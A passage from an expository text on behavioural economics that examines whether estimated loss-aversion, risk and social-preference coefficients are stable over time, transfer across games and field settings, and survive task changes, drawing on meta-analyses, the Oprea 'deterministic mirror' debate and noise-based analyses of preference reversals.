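Suppose Ana's estimated loss aversion is 1.6 on a set of lotteries in May and again in June. Something about her has stayed the same, so the estimate should help predict how she will choose among similar lotteries in July. It may reflect a dislike of losing money, a rule she uses for questions in this format, such as refusing any lottery with a large negative number, or how carefully she reads the questions. All of these can last for months, and a retest can't separate them because it repeats the format.

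On the behavioural reading of preference, this is not much of a problem, because the coefficient only summarises Ana's choices from a certain family of menus. On the mental reading, the same coefficient should appear wherever dislike of losses affects her choices, and the card game suggests that it often doesn't. Only the part that several tasks share could be a general taste, and even that part may reflect skill at arithmetic or memory instead.

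The same limit applies to anyone who wants to build the coefficient into a program that acts for her. A coefficient estimated from her lottery choices can be used to choose lotteries for her, but if the program will make decisions about her pension, its designer would do better to measure her again with choices about pensions.

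## Social preference parameters across games and outside the laboratory

Envy and guilt raise the same questions as risk aversion. Suppose we estimate Ana's guilt coefficient at 0.6 from a game in which she alone decides how to divide money with a stranger. We want to know whether the estimate will be the same in three months, whether it predicts her behaviour when the other person can respond, and whether it predicts how she treats people in the street. The evidence is fairly good on stability, mixed on other games and poor on conduct outside the laboratory.

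### The size of envy and guilt

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt coefficients from 40 articles. Giving more weight to more precise estimates, they found a mean envy coefficient of 0.467 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and a mean guilt coefficient of 0.331 (0.27 to 0.40). A person with these mean coefficients would pay up to 32 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to somebody who has more, and up to 49 cents so that somebody who has less receives a dollar. They would still choose $8 for themselves and $2 for the other person over $5 each, because their guilt coefficient is below 0.5.

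The estimates vary a lot around these means, and many conflict with Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. Of the 145 envy estimates, 57 were zero or negative, and guilt was at least as large as envy in 83 of the 140 cases with an estimate of both. Some of the variation depends on the kind of task, as these unweighted figures show:

| Task | Mean envy | Median envy | Mean guilt | Median guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
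| Games in which the other person also acts | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Choices that one person makes alone | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When somebody else proposes how to divide 10 dollars, a person with an envy of 0.63 refuses offers below about 2.80 dollars, while a person with an envy of 0.12 refuses only those below about 97 cents. Nunnari and Pozzi think that envy estimates from games also include reciprocity, since people may refuse a low offer to punish whoever made it. They also suggest that people feel guiltier about being ahead when they alone caused it. Different people took part in the different tasks, so differences between participants may explain some of the gap between the estimates.

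An earlier version of *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covered 81 estimates of envy and 85 of guilt from 26 articles. The means were 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt, and they depended on the task and the population. The later version has about three quarters more estimates, but the means changed very little. It is less certain that envy is larger than guilt on average, because the order depends on whether we correct for a possible bias towards publishing certain results. Correcting the later figures lowered envy to 0.340 and raised guilt to 0.400, although Nunnari and Pozzi did not find compelling evidence of such a bias.

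### Three types of student

The best evidence for stability comes from *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018). In February 2010, students in Zurich each made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with another person, and 174 of them faced the same choices again in May. In 39 of the choices, the student just picked a division. In the other 78, the student said what they would pick if the other person had first given up a third division, which was either kind or unkind. Comparing choices between the same two divisions with and without this first move separates reciprocity from envy and guilt.

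Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 students whose preferences were not identified because they chose so inconsistently that their estimated choice precision was close to zero. They then fitted a mixture model to the remaining 160. Such a model assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own coefficients. They estimated those coefficients, the size of each type, and the probability that each person belonged to each type. The model with three types sorted people most clearly. With two or four types, the estimates changed significantly between February and May.

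| Type | Share of students | When ahead, would pay | When behind, would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents to give the other person a dollar | 19 cents to give a dollar |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents to give a dollar | 7 cents to give a dollar |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | roughly nothing | 30 cents to destroy a dollar |

(Bruhin and colleagues put the last figure at 78 cents, apparently because of a slip with a sign. In their notation, as in Fehr and Charness's review, envy is a negative α. Nunnari and Pozzi quote an estimate for this type that is equivalent to a Fehr–Schmidt envy of 0.437. Such a person, when behind, values their own dollar at 1.437 and the other person's at −0.437, and would pay 0.437/1.437, or 30 cents. Dividing by 1 − 0.437 instead gives 78 cents. To be willing to pay that much, a person would need an envy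 of about 3.5.)

The coefficients of the three types did not differ significantly between the February and May sessions, and 76% of students fell into the same type both times. Random sorting into types of these sizes would have put about 42% of students in the same type twice. The type made up of students who dislike being behind was the least stable. Only 57% of the students in it in May had been in it in February.

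In May the students also played ten trust games. Another player could choose 600 points for each of them or trust the student. A trusted student could keep 1,200 points and leave the other player with nothing, or give up an amount that ranged from 0 to 900 points so that the other player received 900. If we use the February coefficients and ignore reciprocity, a strongly altruistic student should return the trust if it means giving up less than about 600 points, and a moderately altruistic one if it means giving up less than about 135. A student who only dislikes being behind should never give up any points to return it.

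The strongly altruistic students were indeed by far the most trustworthy, and became less so only when returning trust would have left them well behind. But the students who disliked being behind returned trust about as often as the moderately altruistic ones, which the model cannot explain.

Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 5.9% of the variance in trustworthiness. Adding predictions based on each student's type raised this to 34.9%, and adding individual coefficients raised it only to 37.4%. Part of the first increase probably comes from the games and not the students, because the predictions also depend on how much trustworthiness costs, and most people are less trustworthy when it costs more. The second increase is more informative. Bruhin and colleagues suggest it is small because individual coefficients partly fit noise, which averages out within a type. They took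 the coefficients for these predictions from the May session, so this result is about transfer between games, not stability over time.

The types that researchers find depend partly on the menus and the participants. Earlier studies classified roughly half of their participants as selfish, while Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type. A moderately altruistic person would look selfish if giving someone else a dollar always cost at least 50 cents, and Bruhin and colleagues included much cheaper ways to give. They also found no type that dislikes inequality both when ahead and when behind, although they cite a large German survey in which about two thirds of people did.

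### Danes more than a year apart

Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, tested a broader group, recruited from a random sample of the Danish population. Participants chose between 50 kroner for each person and a series of unequal divisions. Somebody who preferred the equal split to (70, 25) but not to (80, 25), for example, must have a guilt parameter between 0.44 and 0.55. The main analysis excludes 235 of the 885 participants because they made inconsistent choices. Among the other 650, 32% were altruistic whether ahead or behind, 23% disliked inequality in both directions and 20% were selfish.

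More than a year earlier, the same people had played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 50 kroner and could contribute any part of it to a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each krone contributed therefore cost the player half a krone. According to the model, a person with a guilt parameter above 0.5 and no altruism when behind should contribute as much as they expect the others to contribute on average, and a person with a lower guilt parameter should contribute nothing.

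Hedegaard and colleagues predicted each person's contribution from that person's coefficients and stated expectations. The prediction was more closely related to actual contributions than any of 21 other variables, including age, income and IQ, but it explained only about 6% of the variance. People predicted to contribute all 50 kroner contributed only about 10 kroner more than people predicted to contribute nothing.

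Even this may overstate how stable preferences are. People stated their expectations just after deciding what to contribute, so the prediction combines old expectations with newer preferences. A purer test uses only whether the later choices showed generosity when ahead. People who were generous in this sense had contributed about 5 kroner more than others, which explained 2.3% of the variance. Something about these people does seem to have lasted for over a year, but it had only a small effect on what they contributed. (Their preferences also predicted behaviour in a trust game, but that game was part of the same wave as the preference test, so it says nothing about stability.)

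### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same students play four games and analysed the choices of 61 of them. They calculated envy from the lowest offer each student would accept in an ultimatum game. They calculated guilt from a list of choices between £20 for the student with nothing for the other player and various equal payoffs. A student who prefers £14 each to the unequal option has a guilt parameter above 0.3.

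The same threshold applies in another of the games, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first player cooperates, the second can either cooperate, which gives both players 14 pounds, or defect, which gives the second player 17 and the first 7. Defecting is worth 17 − 10β to the second player, who should therefore cooperate only if β is above 0.3. So the students who preferred (14, 14) to (20, 0) on the list should be the ones who cooperate in return.

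Blanco and colleagues found that the model predicted the behaviour of the group fairly well but often failed to predict what each individual would do. For example, suppose the model predicts that students with a guilt parameter above 0.3 will return cooperation. Out of 100 students, 60 are above 0.3 and 60 return cooperation, so the model gets the total right. But if the two are unrelated, only 36 students do both and 16 do neither, so the model is right about 52 students, barely better than tossing a coin. Most earlier evidence for models of this kind came from comparing such totals across different groups of people.

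Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives strongly need not have the others. This fits the gap between games and individual choices in Nunnari and Pozzi's figures. However, each coefficient came from a single list of decisions, and with only 61 students, a true correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. The Danish results correspond to correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.25, so the two studies' findings may not conflict much. A relationship too weak to be useful for predicting individuals can still be clearly detectable in a sample of 650 people.

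### Helping outside the laboratory

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared behaviour in games with behaviour in the field. Participants came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first, they answered 20 questions about how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, including versions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on the way out each met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody.

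Decisions in the games did not explain either the field behaviour or the reports of past behaviour to a significant extent. The seven games involved eight decisions, which can be paired with the five field situations in forty ways. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about two of the forty correlations to be significant by chance alone, so an isolated significant correlation would mean little. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared behaviour with decisions in the games, not with fitted values of α and β, so their results are only indirect evidence about the coefficients.

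One reply is that the study had too little statistical power. Since each participant faced only one of the five situations, each comparison uses about a fifth of the sample. With 200 participants, for example, each comparison would include about 40 people, and a true correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant less than a quarter of the time.

Generosity is also hard to measure from a single act. A generous person may walk past someone in need because they are late for a train. Suppose a decision in a game has a reliability of 0.5, one helping act has a reliability of 0.2, and the underlying dispositions correlate at 0.6. By the formula for measurement error in the previous section, the observed correlation would be only 0.19. Observing each person in many situations would be a much better test.

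I think both replies are good for the field situations. They are weaker for the questionnaire, because every participant answered it and it covers many occasions, yet the games did not explain those answers either. People may misremember or exaggerate how helpful they have been, but then the questionnaire provides no support for the games. Someone who wants to predict whether Ana will help on a particular afternoon also gains little from learning that the underlying correlation might be higher.

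Earlier comparisons of laboratory and field behaviour are inconclusive. Bruhin and colleagues cite several as evidence that trust, charitable giving and contributions to public goods correlate between the two settings, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez classify most of the same studies as mixed. They add that journals may be more willing to publish positive results, especially since a negative result is easy to blame on a poor match between the game and the field behaviour.

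### Adding a Kantian motive

The envy and guilt parameters may transfer poorly because the formula leaves out other reasons for behaving well. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger added one such reason, which is that some people may consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Economists call someone who gives weight to both this and their own payoff *homo moralis*.

Let π(x, y) be a person's payoff from doing x when the other player does y. With envy and guilt included, a simple way to write the utility function is

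$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x) - \alpha \cdot \max(\pi_{other}-\pi_{own},\,0) - \beta \cdot \max(\pi_{own}-\pi_{other},\,0)$$

The Kantian weight κ multiplies the payoff the person would get if the other player also did x. When κ = 0, the model is Fehr and Schmidt's. When κ = 1 and the person feels no envy or guilt, they always do what would be best if both players did it.

Suppose two players face the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma above but choose at the same time, and let p be the probability that a player assigns to the other cooperating. The utility of cooperating minus the utility of defecting is

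$$7\kappa + 10\beta p - 10\alpha(1-p) - 3$$

Guilt matters only if the other player cooperates, envy matters only if the other player defects, and the Kantian term matters in both cases. A player with κ = 0.5 and no envy or guilt therefore cooperates whatever they expect the other player to do. A player with β = 0.6 and no envy or Kantian motive cooperates only if they think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate.

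An analyst who sees only that both players cooperate can't tell them apart without asking what each expected. If a player cooperates while expecting only a 20% chance that the other will, guilt alone could explain it only if the guilt parameter β were above 1.5, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Manski described the same problem for ultimatum offers.

Even knowing people's expectations is not always enough to tell a Kantian from an altruist. In this game, cooperating costs 3 pounds whatever the other player does. In any game with this property, a Kantian with weight κ behaves exactly like an altruist who puts a weight of κ/(1 + κ) on the other person's money and chooses a little more precisely. For example, a Kantian with κ = 0.5 is indistinguishable from such an altruist with a weight of one third. To separate them, an experimenter needs games in which the cost of cooperating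 depends on whether the other player cooperates.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the coefficients jointly and used a mixture model to describe types of people, as Bruhin and colleagues did. When the utility function includes a Kantian term, κ, β no longer has to account for cooperation unrelated to being ahead. About 10% of the estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi pooled come from formulas with a Kantian term, and another 13% come from formulas with reciprocity terms. The pooled means therefore combine coefficients that do not all have quite the same meaning.

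### The same coefficient in another formula

*Inferring Hidden Motives*, the study of how people learn what others value, provides the broadest comparison of utility functions. In the experiment, 73 students repeatedly chose between two random ways of dividing points between themselves and another student, and also predicted each other's choices. The study compares how well 526 utility functions fit these choices and predictions, with a penalty for extra parameters. Fehr and Schmidt's function ranked 292nd. The best function has separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt, plus three exponents that let people react more or less than proportionally to larger amounts.

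In the best formula, the guilt coefficient averaged 0.26 and the envy coefficient 0.02, and 68% of students had a higher coefficient for guilt than for envy. The study presents this as a reversal of the order that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But we can't directly compare these coefficients with Fehr and Schmidt's, because the new formula has a term for altruism and theirs doesn't.

A simpler case, with no exponents and a weight of 1 on the chooser's own money, shows why. Suppose one person has an altruism of 0.2, an envy of 0.2 and a guilt of 0.4. When this person is behind, altruism and envy cancel out, so the other person's money doesn't affect their choices. When they are ahead, a dollar for either person is worth 0.6 to them. A second person, with no altruism, no envy and a guilt of 0.5, also ignores the other's money when behind and values both people's money equally when ahead. The two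 differ in altruism, envy and guilt, but they would make the same choices from every menu, apart from a small difference in precision that an analyst couldn't separate from the scale of utility.

We can therefore roughly convert the study's averages into Fehr and Schmidt's parameters. If we ignore the exponents, envy is just below zero and guilt is between about 0.25 and 0.4. These values are close to Nunnari and Pozzi's medians for choices that one person makes alone, which are −0.07 for envy and 0.31 for guilt. So the result looks more like what other researchers have found with the same kind of task than like a reversal.

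The example also shows that, without exponents, no amount of data on such choices could separate altruism from envy and guilt. In the linear version, envy and guilt are not separately identified even when the formula treats being behind and being ahead differently, although *Inferring Hidden Motives* states that this difference is enough. The best formula therefore depends on its exponents to separate the motives, but the study's own simulations recovered two of the three exponents poorly. True and estimated values correlated at 0.39 for the exponent on the chooser's own payoff and at 0.37 for the one on inequality. The finding that a third of the students put a negative weight on the other person's payoff also depends on this separation. The students earned course credit instead of money and might meet the same partner again, so some of their apparent spite could have been an attempt to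 influence later rounds.

The formula that fits best overall doesn't fit every student best. When the study allowed two formulas, 37 of the 73 students were better described by the second, which compares each payoff with the midpoint of the scale and gives extra weight to shortfalls. Adding this formula improved the fit only slightly, from 95.4% to 98.1% of the fit achieved by choosing the best formula for each student separately. The choice of formula hardly affects predictions in this experiment, but for about half the students it determines whether an analyst describes them as disliking losses or doesn't mention losses at all.

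## Experiments that change the task and keep the payoffs

When a coefficient fails to transfer from one game to another, correlations rarely show what it was measuring. An experimenter can investigate this more directly by changing one feature of a task and estimating the coefficient again. Suppose Ana's β of 0.6 measures her dislike of being ahead of another person. If we replace that person with an empty chair, so that any money she gives up goes back to the experimenter, her β should fall to zero. It should stay at 0.6 if we only reword the question.

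If β fell only to 0.2 with the empty chair, at least part of the original estimate would have come from something other than guilt, such as a habit of picking equal numbers. Ana might still feel some guilt. Most experiments of this kind study risk, and their results cast doubt on a literal reading of the coefficients, although one of the best-known findings is weaker than it first appeared.

### Lotteries without the risk

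Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contain $25 each and 90 are empty. Under the lottery rule, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, which gives a 10% chance of $25. Under the rule Oprea calls the lottery's "deterministic mirror", the computer adds up the contents of all the boxes and pays a hundredth of the total, which is $2.50 for certain.

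In the main experiment, 184 people faced twelve lotteries and twelve mirrors. For most of them, they filled in a price list, choosing in each row between the boxes and a sure amount that rose by a dollar per row. The row where they switched gave their valuation. Somebody who values a 10% chance of 25 dollars at 6 dollars seems to treat the chance as if it were 24%, since 6 is 24% of 25. Economists call this probability weighting, and it might be a matter of taste. But valuing that lottery's mirror, which pays 2.50 for certain, at 6 dollars can only be a mistake, because it means turning down a sure 5 dollars for a sure 2.50.

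Prospect theory predicts that people overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue likely ones, and that their attitude to risk reverses when the gains become losses. Participants showed this whole pattern with the lotteries, and it was 97% as strong with the mirrors.

To measure loss aversion, Oprea offered a choice between nothing and an even mix of a fixed loss and a gain that rose from row to row. Suppose 50 boxes contain a loss of 10 dollars and 50 contain a gain of 16 dollars. A person who refuses the lottery version appears to have a loss-aversion coefficient κ above 1.6, but refusing the mirror version means turning down a certain 3 dollars. The lotteries gave values of κ between 1.5 and almost 2, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

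People who showed these patterns more strongly in the mirrors also tended to do so in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of people showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of errors people make because valuing a list of possible payoffs takes effort. He also concluded that policymakers should not treat these errors as what people want.

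The patterns also appeared when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, which made the arithmetic much easier. Among students playing for five times the money, the patterns were somewhat weaker in the mirrors relative to the lotteries (82% as strong for probability weighting and 54% for loss aversion). In another version, participants stated a value directly instead of using a price list, which moved valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

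### Whether people understood the boxes

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and reported their main results on Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Participants answered comprehension questions about each payment rule before valuing boxes under it, and 75% made at least one error across the two sets of questions. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was their true value, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory. In the whole sample, 21% of people gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of 25 dollars above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

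Confused or careless people can produce Oprea's pattern without having any particular attitude to risk. Suppose 70% of a group value every mirror correctly and the other 30% pick a row at random on a price list from $0 to $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's average valuation is $5.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for the mirror worth $22.50. The group seems to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, though nobody in it does. The medians are still $2.50 and $22.50, because most of the group valued both mirrors correctly.

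As Wu (2025) argues in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, random answers could also explain the correlation across people. Someone who answers carelessly in one half of the experiment probably does so in the other, and will show the pattern in both.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each error before continuing. The share of participants making errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% consistently answered as if they believed the mirrors were lotteries. Even among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors departed from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were about as strongly correlated as in the full sample.

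Oprea also points out that about three quarters of departures from the true value went in that direction, and takes this as a sign of systematic shortcuts. But random answers would be just as lopsided. For a mirror worth 2.50, nine tenths of a list from 0 to 25 lies above the true value, and for a mirror worth 6.25, three quarters of it does. Passing the comprehension questions didn't rule out carelessness either, since 12.4% of the people who made no errors on them gave incoherent valuations.

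The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Oprea counts careless answers as a response to complexity, because people give them to save effort, and the critics agree that such answers had a huge effect on these data. They disagree about whether earlier experiments had the same problem. The critics have the better case on this point, because participants in those experiments were incoherent much less often.

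New data are more useful than further analysis of the old. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result towards an even split, not towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. Ferdinand Vieider ran a binary-choice experiment and, Oprea reports, found nearly identical behaviour with lotteries and mirrors. George Wu ran another and found large differences. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

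A much larger set of experiments, with over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, also favours the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between lotteries and also to make riskless versions of the same choices. They stressed the absence of risk in some treatments, and in other analyses they counted only the tasks that a participant had understood. Either way, the usual patterns stayed strong in the risky choices and shrank sharply in the riskless ones. The patterns they studied were a general dislike of small gambles and the common ratio effect (explained below), so the study does not directly test Oprea's results on probability weighting and loss aversion.

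Researchers have applied the same idea to delayed payments. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, recall an earlier study in which they and others concluded that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake. People who discounted hyperbolically also made similar errors in comparable calculations that involved no waiting. Carelessness could also explain that correlation, but the study had other evidence. For example, discounting became more hyperbolic when the experimenters made the problems more complex.

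### Wakker's objection

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, expects further experiments with suitable incentives and instructions to show that people who understand the mirrors still misvalue them in the way Oprea described, but argues that this would support prospect theory rather than refute it. Kahneman and Tversky derived their theory from general features of perception, such as judging a temperature by comparison with what one is used to, and expected these features to affect judgements with and without risk. They also wrote that the resulting departures from expected utility were normatively unacceptable. A pattern can therefore be a real feature of risky choice even if it is irrational and also appears in choices without risk.

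Part of the dispute is over the word "preference". Oprea uses it only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare. Wakker uses it, as many economists do, for whatever people's choices reveal, mistakes included. On Wakker's usage, κ = 1.8 correctly describes how Ana chooses among lotteries, and the results with mirrors don't change that. On Oprea's usage, the same number may be a poor measure of how much Ana minds losing money.

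Wakker's objection succeeds as a defence of prospect theory, but it doesn't justify acting on κ as if it were Ana's wish, and Wakker doesn't recommend doing so. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker proposed estimating probability weighting and loss aversion to remove their influence, then basing decisions on what was left. A financial adviser who followed this proposal would measure Ana's κ and then choose for her as though it were 1.

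### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that changing how people express a preference could apparently reverse it, though it should make no difference. For example, an 80% chance of 20 dollars and a 20% chance of 80 dollars both pay 16 dollars on average. Many people offered a pair like this choose the safer gamble, yet name a higher price for the riskier one when they value each separately. With the utility function used earlier, the choice implies a risk-aversion coefficient r above zero, while the prices imply an r below zero.

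One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the prize. People start from 80 dollars and don't adjust far enough downwards for the small chance of winning it. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chances.

Slovic and others drew a more radical conclusion from such preference reversals, that people often have no settled preference between two gambles and construct one when asked, relying on whatever the question makes prominent. If so, when an analyst gets r = 0.3 from Ana's choices and r = −0.1 from her prices, neither is the true value, because Ana had no r before the questions. Economists who disagree think that people do have stable preferences and that at least one of the methods measures them badly. Some of them recommend simple choices as the standard for judging other methods.

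### Why stable preferences can give different answers

Both conclusions rest on the assumption that a stable preference would produce the same results either way. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption is generally false if people's answers contain noise.

Suppose a certain lottery is worth y* to Ana. When she chooses between the lottery and a sure amount y, she acts as if the lottery were worth y* plus a random error. When she states a value for the lottery, she reports y* plus an error from a different distribution. The probabilities that she seems to prefer the sure amount are then

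$$P_{choice} = F_c(y - y^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{valuation} = F_v(y - y^*)$$

where F_c(z) is the probability that her error in choosing is at most z, and F_v(z) is the same for stating a value. The two probabilities are equal for every sure amount only if the two kinds of error have the same distribution, and there is no particular reason why they should.

Say y* is 12 dollars and both errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 dollars for choices and 1 dollar for valuations.

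| Sure amount | Ana chooses it over the lottery | Ana states a lower value for the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 31% | 2% |
| 12 dollars | 50% | 50% |
| 14 dollars | 69% | 98% |

The lottery is always worth 12 dollars to Ana. But an experimenter who offered her 10 dollars would conclude that she is more cautious when she chooses than when she states a value, while one who offered 14 would conclude the opposite.

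If errors are symmetric, one person's probability of favouring the lottery may differ between choices and valuations, but both probabilities must be on the same side of 50%. This need not hold for the proportions in a group. For example, half of a group might prefer the lottery, choose at random and state their values precisely, while the other half prefer the sure amount, choose precisely and state their values at random. Then 75% of choices favour the sure amount (half of the first half's and all of the second's), but only 25% of valuations do. This looks like a large preference reversal, although nobody's preferences have changed.

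Experimenters can rule out such a group by assuming that people's noise is unrelated to their tastes. O'Donoghue and colleagues work out which pairs of percentages are possible under various assumptions. If errors are symmetric and nothing else is known, three quarters of all conceivable pairs are consistent with stable preferences. If tastes are also symmetrically distributed and unrelated to noise, only the half in which both percentages fall on the same side of 50% are consistent. Under slightly stronger assumptions that economists often make, the two percentages are equal only when the sure amount matches the group's average valuation. Stable preferences would therefore hardly ever produce the equality that the traditional test requires.

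### What 747 experiments show

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to two existing datasets. The first contains 323 experiments, nearly all on preference reversals. The second contains 424 experiments, taken from two recent papers, in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In about 70–80% of experiments, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when stating valuations, consistent with the traditional view.

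Most of these results are still compatible with stable preferences. Even under the assumptions that rule out half of the pairs, only 45% of experiments in the first set and 23% in the second fell outside the permitted range. After allowing for sampling variation, O'Donoghue and colleagues could reject stability in only 20% and 12%.

This is not strong evidence that preferences are stable, because half of all conceivable results would pass the test, so it can easily miss instability. The second set allows a better test, since it links each person's choices to that person's own valuations. Suppose the average valuation of a lottery is 12 dollars. Someone who says 14 has probably overstated a little, and their true value is likely to be between 12 and 14, so they should take a sure 14 dollars more than half the time. Choices often failed to match predictions of this kind.

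O'Donoghue and colleagues then assumed that tastes and errors are normally distributed, which let them estimate the average value of a lottery separately from choices and from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The simpler test had seldom contradicted stability on the same data, so much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from that test's weakness.

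Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the other half. When people compared a sure amount with a lottery, choices tended to imply more risk aversion if the lottery had two possible outcomes, and valuations tended to imply more if it had three. When people compared two lotteries, there was no consistent difference between choices and valuations.

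So the old finding that choices make people look more cautious holds only for some tasks, and an analyst can't convert an r estimated from valuations into an r for choices by adding a fixed amount. The pattern fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences from the details of the question. It also fits a theory in which people have stable preferences but perceive values noisily, so each format biases their answers differently. Some of the rejections may only show that tastes and errors aren't normally distributed. O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed data that others had collected for different purposes, and recommend new experiments designed for this question.

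### The other options on the menu

An experimenter can also keep a question the same and change the questions around it. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss. Some people saw flips with a wide range of gains and a narrow range of losses, and others saw the opposite. By changing the ranges, Walasek and Stewart could make estimated loss aversion disappear or even reverse.

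They had predicted this from a theory that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. If gains go up to 40 dollars and losses only to 20, a gain of 20 is middling while a loss of 20 is the worst possible, so a coin flip to win or lose 20 dollars looks bad. The same flip looks good when the ranges are swapped. On this account, studies usually find loss aversion partly because experimenters tend to offer larger gains than losses.

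Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated κ from different gambles in each group. When André and de Langhe used only the gambles that everyone had seen, κ no longer differed between groups, but the groups still accepted very different proportions of those gambles. These results are compatible because a fitted model may include a general readiness to accept gambles as well as κ, and changing the range can affect that readiness without changing κ. Context clearly changed people's choices, but whether that counts as a change in loss aversion depends on which parameter accounts for it.

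The economist John List made a similar change to the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to share money with another. In List's 2007 experiment, each person had 5 dollars and the dictator had another 5 to share. When dictators could only give, 71% of them gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to 5 dollars, 10% did.

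Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no such drop. The dictator starts with 10 dollars and the other person with 5, so dictators with a guilt coefficient above 0.5 should give whether or not they can also take. Only those below 0.5 should change their behaviour when taking is allowed, by taking money instead of leaving the split unchanged.

The list of options plausibly changes what an action means. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the standard game, but it is fairly decent when the dictator could have taken money. In experiments published in 2008, Nicholas Bardsley also found that adding options to take money reduced giving, and he suggested that some generosity in the standard game is an artefact of offering people nothing to do but give. An economist could account for these results by adding a term to the utility function for how an action compares with the alternatives.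 But then β alone would no longer predict how someone divides money, and an analyst would have to know how each new menu affects people's sense of what is decent.

### Three ways to tell mistakes from preferences

These experiments leave an analyst with choices that conflict and no obvious way to tell which of them express what the person wants. One response is to discard the mistakes and estimate coefficients from the rest. Bernheim and colleagues tested three methods of finding the mistakes. They call a choice improvable if a planner would choose differently given the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to work out the best option. (An improvable choice may still be sensible for the person, if finding a better one would take too much effort.)

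They applied the methods to two well-known patterns. One is refusing small gambles that pay more on average than a sure alternative. The other is the common ratio effect, in which many people prefer 30 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 40 dollars, but prefer a 20% chance of 40 dollars to a 25% chance of 30 dollars. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the 30 dollars in the first pair should also prefer it in the second.

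| Method | What counts as a sign of a mistake | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | The person misunderstands the options or payoffs | They are not due to misunderstanding |
| Ask about confidence | The person doubts that the choice was their best one | People who don't show the patterns are making mistakes |
| Compare with riskless versions | The same pattern appears where it is clearly an error | People who show the patterns are making mistakes |

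Each method has a weakness. Checking understanding gives few false alarms, but it missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the riskless tasks, where errors are easy to identify. It probably misses at least as many in the risky tasks, so its results for the two patterns are not reassuring. Oprea used the other method, comparison with riskless versions, but Bernheim and colleagues found that the similarity mostly disappeared when people weren't confused. An analyst also can't use the results to judge whether the riskless task was a suitable comparison, because that would assume the answer.

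The dispute over confidence is harder to settle. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had been unsure, and the most common main reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues took this to mean that people were often reporting doubt about the gamble's outcome, not their decision. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave this main reason, people said the uncertain outcome had made it hard to know which option was best. Since this is doubt about the decision, most people seem to have understood the question about confidence.

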